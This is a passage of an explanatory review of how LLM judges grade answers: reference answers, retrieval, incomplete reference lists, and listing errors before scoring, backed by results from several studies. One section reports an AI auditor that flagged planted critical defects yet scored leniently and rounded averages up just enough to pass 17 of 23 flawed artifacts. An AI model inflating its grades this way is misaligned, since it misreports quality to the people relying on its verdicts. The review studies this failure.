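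Suppose an article reports that a bridge closed on Monday and that repairs will cost £2 million. If the reference mentions only the closure, it doesn't support a summary's true statement about the cost, but a judge with the article could confirm it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference even when it also had the article because two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and a long article. They did not test this explanation, but the judge's false alarm rate with both texts was much closer to its rate with the reference alone than with the article alone.

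The researchers ran the condition with both texts twice more and got nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.619 and 0.627. These repeats used the same judge and articles, so they show only that random variation between runs is small. The figures also depend on a language model's decisions about which sentences the judge's complaints referred to. When a second model checked a sample of these decisions, it credited the judge with fewer detections, but the reduction was similar with and without the article. The researchers also did not vary the instructions, so telling the judge that the reference is one good summary among many might reduce the damage.

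This effect could not have appeared in the FBI study, where the reference was the original text behind each faulty copy.

### Questions with one right answer

References helped on HaluEval's questions, which have one correct answer each. On 500 pairs of correct and made-up answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a reference nor source material, 0.852 with the source material and 0.919 with only the reference answer. Adding the reference to the source material raised accuracy by 0.051.

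Kumar and colleagues warn that the reference has an advantage partly because the correct answer under review repeats it. The judge can accept that answer by matching the words, which explains a false alarm rate of only 4.4%. They consider the detection rate a fairer comparison, and on that measure the reference has a much smaller lead over the source material, 88.2% to 85.0%. They had not planned this test in advance, but two repeats gave almost the same results.

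The references in both collections were correct, but they differed in whether they covered everything a sound answer might include. Many practical questions fall between these two cases. A medical answer may have one correct dose but many acceptable ways to explain it, so a reference could be reliable for checking the dose but misleading for checking the explanation.

### When a list of references is incomplete

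Even a short factual question can have more correct answers than its reference list includes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, from August 2026, tested this on 624 answers to general-knowledge questions. A judge that compared each answer with a list of references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the list was incomplete.

More than 90% of the mistakes were false alarms. A match with the reference was good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. The list of reference answers can be out of date as well as incomplete, for example when a question asks for a record that someone has since broken.

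EVOUNA, a larger collection of answers, showed the same imbalance. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA's reference-based labels mark as incorrect are factually correct. Only about 4% of the answers marked as correct are factually wrong.

Incomplete references also distort tests of judges. If a tester counts every answer missing from the reference list as an error, a judge that accepts a correct but unlisted answer appears to have missed an error. Planted errors avoid this problem when someone confirms that each edit makes the answer worse.

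### Checking the references

Expert review is the most direct way to find bad references, but it takes a lot of work. In the physics audit, reviewers wrote 446 assessments of 250 questions, and many of the questions still needed a third opinion.

Ansari and colleagues chose questions from four of their benchmarks by checking only rejected answers. This saves time and works well for finding false alarms, but it misses any reference that contains the same mistake as the answer, because the judge accepts that answer. A developer who also wants to find missed errors has to check a sample of accepted answers.

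Another shortcut is to look for questions on which several models agree with each other but not with the reference. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tried this on cybersecurity benchmarks, flagging a question if at least half of the models chose the same wrong answer according to the reference. An automated checker found that the reference was wrong in only 23.8% of the flagged questions it examined. In 65.4%, it found that the reference was right and the models were wrong. A reviewer would still save time by starting with the flagged questions, but replacing their references with the models' shared answer would add more errors than it fixed.

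The medical audit had more success with a stricter rule, which selected 94 questions where none of the twelve models had matched the published key and at least eight had chosen the same answer. The audit rejected the key on 59 of them. It kept the key on the other 35, which suggests that at least eight models had made the same mistake on each. Models are more likely to share a mistake on a multiple-choice question because it has only a few options. Even so, if one of those models had written the reference, a judge using it would have accepted the same mistake from all the others.

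For the same reason, a reference needs to be checked by a different method from the one that produced it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced mistakes that had entered both the references and the procedure for replaying them, so running the procedure again would not reveal them. A judge can also pick up the same mistakes as its references during training. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that one reward model (a model that scores answers during training) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels in the audited benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because it had trained on those labels. Land also found that newer benchmarks often copy labels, including wrong ones, from older benchmarks.

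### Supplying several references

If a question has a few known answers, a developer can list them all for the judge. The judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gives a reference answer and other acceptable answers, and tells the judge to count any of them as fully correct. The judge is also told to accept extra details that don't contradict the answer. The paper uses this prompt to score answers but doesn't measure how much listing the other acceptable answers helps.

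More references should reduce false alarms, because a sound answer has more chances to match. They could also let more errors through, because a judge that accepts any match will accept an answer that matches a wrong entry on the list. Even with lists, the judges in the August 2026 study raised 66 false alarms, and no list could cover every good summary of an article.

### Adding evidence from sources

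The judge can instead consult a source when an answer doesn't match the reference. FactForm, a grader from the August 2026 study, does this. A language model writes search queries from the question alone and turns passages from Wikipedia into a short factual note. If the answer matches a reference, FactForm normally accepts it, although a false statement about the main point still lowers the score. If it doesn't match, FactForm usually grades it against the note. If the note isn't enough to decide, the judge uses its own knowledge.

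FactForm raised far fewer false alarms than an ordinary judge that had only the references, but it missed more errors. The researchers tested both on 384 new answers that people had checked for factual accuracy, using a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is always wrong. On sound answers, the average error was 0.082 for FactForm and 0.198 for the ordinary judge. On faulty answers, it was 0.073 for FactForm and 0.027 for the ordinary judge.

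The evidence accounts for about half of FactForm's improvement over ordinary judges. Giving those judges the same notes reduced the average of the two error figures by 0.017 to 0.019. The rest of the improvement came from how FactForm uses the notes and turns its decisions into a score.

When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge the source for a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the correct source. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the correct source did much less harm, reducing the detection rate by 2 to 5 points.

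The judge may not need the whole source either. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it detected 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

Retrieval helps most when the references are incomplete. On answers that EVOUNA's reference-based labels mark as correct, the ordinary judge had a lower average error than FactForm (0.192 compared with 0.244). FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer. A developer with complete and current references therefore has little reason to add retrieval to every grading request, but could use it to recheck answers the judge rejects.

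## Listing the errors before giving a score

A reference answer or a source gives the judge new information, while listing the errors first only changes the order of the work. The judge writes down what is wrong with an answer, and then the judge or a formula sets the grade.

When a judge lists errors before giving a score, the list shows where the grade goes wrong. In two 2026 studies, judges found serious errors and still gave high scores. Calculating the score from the list by a fixed rule would prevent this, but it would also deduct points for every error the judge invents. Most of the evidence that listing errors improves grading comes from translation, and a recent test on mathematics found no benefit from extra checking before scoring.

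### From a noticed error to a lower grade

A judge might give 9 out of 10 to the egg answer containing the error "60 − 17 = 47" for any of three reasons. If it missed the error, it needs a reference or more skill. If it noticed the error but treated it as trivial, it needs clearer rules on severity. If it called the error serious and still gave a 9, it should not choose the score.

Judges' explanations help distinguish these cases. In the FBI study, when GPT-4-Turbo failed to penalise an error under the plain prompt, it rarely mentioned a mistake, which suggests it had missed most of those errors. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, a linguist read two judges' wrong verdicts. One judge, POLLUX, made 77 mistakes, on 5% of the questions. More of its mistakes than the other judge's combined mostly plausible reasoning with a verdict that did not follow from it.

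A judge can also give the right verdict without finding the error. In their profiles of seven judges, Li and colleagues had another model check whether the explanation for each correct choice identified the relevant error or point of comparison. They used 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations passed this check for 83.3% of its correct choices, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's for 44.4%. Many of Flash's correct choices may therefore have been guesses or based on general impressions.

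### How translation graders turn errors into a score

Professional translation graders often use a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They mark each faulty passage, name the type of error and label its severity. A formula then subtracts points, commonly with these weights:

score = −25 × (critical errors) − 5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) gives a language model similar instructions. Its prompt defines critical errors as those that prevent understanding. Major errors disrupt the text but leave it understandable, and minor errors neither disrupt the text nor prevent understanding.

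A translation with one major error (a mistranslated phrase) and two minor errors (a misspelling and a misplaced comma) scores −5 − 1 − 1 = −7, and a translation without errors scores 0. The score becomes −2 if the judge overlooks the mistranslation, −3 if it calls the mistranslation minor, and −12 if it finds all three errors and invents another major one.

Some judges list errors but don't use the formula. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes one approach in which the marked errors determine the score and another in which the model follows the MQM guidelines but gives a score directly. Only the formula guarantees that a listed error lowers the score.

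### Early tests in translation

Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared listing errors with direct scoring on the same models, using translations from 54 systems in three language pairs. To list errors, the judge identified major and minor ones in one request and counted them in a second. A formula then calculated the score. The table shows how often the judges ranked two translation systems in the same order as human experts. Guessing would give 50%.

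| Judge | Direct score | List, then count in a second request | List and count in one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.5% | 91.2% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.1% | 85.4% | 56.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.7% | 84.0% | 60.2% |

Listing also improved the scoring of individual translations in eight of nine combinations of judge and language pair, by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. In the ninth, accuracy fell by 1 point.

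The same method was worse than direct scoring when Llama and Mixtral had to list and count the errors in one request. Lu and colleagues suggest that separate requests let the model handle one task at a time and make counting mistakes less likely. Replacing the second request with a simple program that counted the listed errors lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Current models should be much better at counting, but a program is still cheaper and safer.

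The comparison is somewhat biased towards listing, because the listing prompt included a worked example and the direct prompt did not. For each judge, the researchers also chose the weight for major errors that gave the best average result.

Kocmi and Federmann's results suggest a smaller benefit. On the same collection of translations, GPT-4 ranked 89.4% of system pairs correctly with error listing, compared with 89.8% and 87.6% for two versions of direct scoring. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked 86.5% correctly with listing, compared with 86.9% and 86.5% without it. On a newer test set, GPT-4 with error listing ranked systems better than any other method in the competition. None of these tests used planted errors.

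### Critical findings that barely moved the score

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested error listing using planted errors. They propose replacing research papers with "artifacts", sets of linked files that record a project's claims, experiments, code and failed attempts. An AI auditor reads each artifact, lists its problems and how severe they are, and scores six qualities from 1 to 5.

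The researchers took artifacts made from 23 machine-learning papers and injected five defects into each.

| Injected defect | Found, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 |
| A claim in favour of an approach recorded as a dead end | 23 |
| A narrow result restated as a universal one | 23 |
| A main claim with no statement of what would disprove it | 21 |
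| An experiment linked to a claim that doesn't exist | 5 |

The auditor found 95 of the 115 defects (83%). It missed most of the experiments with a broken link because it worked through the artifact claim by claim and didn't check every experiment. A program could find all the broken links by looking up each one.

The auditor's scores did not reflect its findings. It flagged 22 of the 23 dead-end claims as critical. The rubric prescribes a score of 1 for the relevant quality when the claims contradict the record of failed attempts, and 2 when the record is merely formulaic. The auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in all 22 cases. It may have weighed one contradiction against an otherwise good record, but the rubric did not allow for that.

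The auditor also inflated the overall grade. For 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded its average score up just enough to clear the acceptance threshold, although each artifact contained five planted defects.

The study shows a gap between findings and scores more clearly than it shows how well listing works. The researchers did not run the auditor on artifacts without injected defects, so its false alarm rate is unknown. They also counted leniently, treating a defect as found if any finding concerned the same claim or experiment, even one that gave a different severity or assigned the problem to a different quality. Finally, they never had the auditor give scores without listing problems first.

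### Student mistakes that the judge named and forgave

The judges in *RealMath-Eval* made a similar mistake with real errors. The benchmark contains 224 exam solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. The judges received a reference solution that showed how many points each stage was worth, and they had to explain their reasoning before scoring.

Experts applied the same scheme consistently. When a second person regraded 50 solutions, the two grades matched exactly for 82% and never differed by two points or more. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on more than a quarter of the solutions.

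In one of the published cases, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x*, which equals sin 2*x*, with 2 sin 2*x*. Gemini identified this as a major error but gave the solution 11 out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. Gemini awarded points for the later steps because they followed logically from the wrong function, which happened to have the same minimum as the right one.

In another case, a student tested only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving a general rule, and then left a term out of a sum. Gemini named both faults. It took off one point for the missing proof and three for the sum, giving the answer 10 out of 14, compared with the expert's 5.

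These are examples the researchers selected, so they don't show how often Gemini gave credit despite an error it had identified. In two other published cases, it gave credit for work that the student had not fully written out. The researchers attributed 26 of Gemini's 64 large grading mistakes to disagreement over how serious an error was, 20 to gaps in logic and 18 to missing steps or poor presentation.

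The researchers also told Gemini to verify every step before scoring, which is the closest recent test of checking first. The instruction did not help. The share of solutions on which Gemini's score was at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%, and exact agreement with the experts fell from 37.7% to 35.3%. With 224 solutions, the rise could be due to chance.

The wording of the new prompt may also have encouraged the judge to score generously. It told the judge to find the first error and then check whether later steps were consistent with it. Gemini had used the same reasoning to justify 11 points for the trigonometry solution. The ordinary prompt already asked for an analysis before the score, so the test compares more checking with less, rather than listing errors with scoring directly.

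Showing Gemini two graded solutions to the same problem made little difference, and 26.0% of its grades were still at least two points off. A few examples therefore seem to do little to change how the judge rates the severity of errors.

All four judges graded solutions written by language models more accurately than students' solutions to the same problems. Gemini's grades were at least two points off on 12.8% of the model-written solutions. Untidy presentation is probably not the main reason for the difference, because when a model rewrote 72 badly graded student solutions in textbook style, the grades for 89% of them were still at least two points off. Language models also write many of the injected errors used to test judges, so those tests may overstate how well judges assess the severity of people's mistakes.

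### Calculating the score from the list

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge should list findings and a fixed rule should calculate the verdict from them. A rule that rejected any artifact with a critical finding would have rejected at least 22 of the 23 artifacts, and the auditor could not have avoided this by rounding up an average. The same findings would always produce the same verdict, and anyone who disagreed with it could look for the finding that caused it.

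A developer can also change the weights without running the judge again. When Lu and colleagues varied the penalty for a major error, accuracy fell substantially if that penalty was less than three times the penalty for a minor error, but barely changed above five times. The judges' severity labels were therefore useful.

The rule has to suit the task, though. If the trigonometry solution had lost a flat five points for its major error, it would still have received 9 out of 14, far above the expert's 2. A better rule for that exam would give no points for work that depends on the first error. The judge would report where the error is and which later steps rely on it, and a program would add up the remaining points.

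A fixed rule also can't correct a wrong severity label. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) had people and models give scores from 0 to 100 to the same 64 items, which contained different types of error. People scored items with a wrong colour about 20 points lower than items with a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two about equally. People scored items with a wrong gender 28 points lower than items with a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored them only 9 points lower. A developer could avoid relying on the judge's severity labels by assigning a fixed penalty to each type of error, but would then have to decide in advance which types matter.

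### When the judge invents errors

A judge that has to look for errors may report some that aren't there. Under a fixed rule that deducts points for each reported error, these false reports lower the score, whereas a judge scoring holistically can mention a doubtful point without changing the grade.

An early version of Kocmi and Federmann's prompt included a category for "locale convention", meaning local formats for things such as dates and currencies. GPT flagged a correct translation of a Czech sentence for mentioning euros, perhaps because the Czech Republic doesn't use them. Across 15 languages, this category accounted for 32% of the errors that GPT-3.5-Turbo reported.

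When the researchers removed the category, the model reported about half of these errors under other headings and dropped the rest. The total number of reported errors fell by 15%. Removing the category improved the ranking of Czech and German translation systems by 1.7 points, but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points over all 15 languages and by 3.3 points on the public test set. Some of the dropped reports may therefore have been useful, or at least related to quality.

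In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), GPT-4o marked 258 errors in a set of summaries, while one person marked 176 and another 154. Only about 14% of GPT-4o's marks overlapped with the first person's, compared with 31% of the second person's. The two people also mostly disagreed with each other, so some of GPT-4o's other marks may be real errors, but its list would be a poor basis for deducting points automatically.

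False complaints are easier to measure on error-free answers. In Kumar and colleagues' RAGTruth test, the judge made more than three complaints per error-free answer, even when it had the source. If each complaint took off one point, these answers would lose more points on average than an answer with three real minor errors should lose.

Severity weights can limit the damage from errors that the judge invents. Suppose each minor error deducts one point and the judge invents, at random, an average of one per sound answer. About 63% of sound answers would then lose at least one point, but if an answer fails only when it loses at least five points, fewer than 1% would fail. If the judge also invented a major error, which deducts five points, in 10% of sound answers, at least 10% would fail.

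Some tests of error listing don't penalize errors that a model makes up. *FLAWS* (2025), in which models look for errors inserted into scientific papers, counts a list as successful if any passage on it matches an inserted error. A model can therefore raise its success rate by listing more passages.

### Quotes, empty lists and second checks

One common precaution is to make the judge quote the faulty passage. Under the prompt in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), the judge must quote and explain each error and leave out passages without errors. A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the answer, but not whether they are wrong. For example, when GPT complained about euros, it quoted a real word from a correct translation.

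Omissions are also difficult because the answer contains no wrong text to quote. In one example in that prompt, a translation leaves out "the account holder", so the quote is blank and only the explanation identifies the problem. A program that discarded every finding without a quote would discard this valid one. A citation from the source could still point to the missing content, and such citations modestly reduced false complaints in Kumar and colleagues' test.

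Asking the judge to be less strict may not make it mark fewer errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, models marked more errors after the researchers asked them to be lenient and showed them an example of a correct passage.

Another precaution is to tell the judge that the list may be empty. A prompt in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) has the judge write "NO_ERRORS" if it finds none. This is sensible, since a judge that has to list errors will list some even when there are none, but it isn't sufficient. Kocmi and Federmann's prompt also offered a no-error option, and GPT still flagged the euros.

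More recent judges do often leave the error list empty when an answer is sound. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges could report any number of problems, including none, and had to choose a reason for each from a fixed set. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge said the cited document had been replaced.

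To measure false alarms, they gave the judges the same answers but changed the date in the question to one when the old standard still applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B accepted nearly all of these answers. In a smaller pilot, another open model had flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. Requiring judges to give the right reason would not have revealed this problem, because "replaced" was the right reason whenever the answer was out of date.

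When the judges received misleading help, they also gave empty lists for answers that contained real errors. The researchers removed some replacement standards from a record of current standards, so the record wrongly listed the old ones as in force. The table shows how many of 24 such errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Both documents | Both documents and the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
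| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

In most of the missed cases, the judge reported no problem at all. For Gemini, this was partly because it had to choose from a fixed list of reasons. When the researchers added the option "the record conflicts with the evidence", Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other judges rarely or never did. A list of permitted errors can therefore keep a judge from reporting an error that fits none of its categories, much as a checklist can leave an error out of the score.

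A second pass could check each listed error before the formula deducts points. None of these studies measured how well this works, but a simple calculation shows what it would have to achieve. Suppose an answer fails if its list contains a major error. If the judge finds a share *n* of real major errors and invents one in a share *f* of answers, independently of whether it finds the real one, then:

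Youden's J = *n* × (1 − *f*)

If the second pass keeps a share *k* of the real errors and a share *m* of the invented ones, J becomes:

*k* × *n* × (1 − *m* × *f*)

Suppose the second pass wrongly removes 10% of the real errors. If the judge invented an error in 20% of answers, the second pass must remove more than 44% of those invented errors to raise J. If the judge invented one in 50% of answers, removing just over 11% is enough. A second pass is most useful for judges that invent many errors. It will help less if the same model does both passes, because a model that marks euros as a mistake in a Czech text may do so again when checking its own list.
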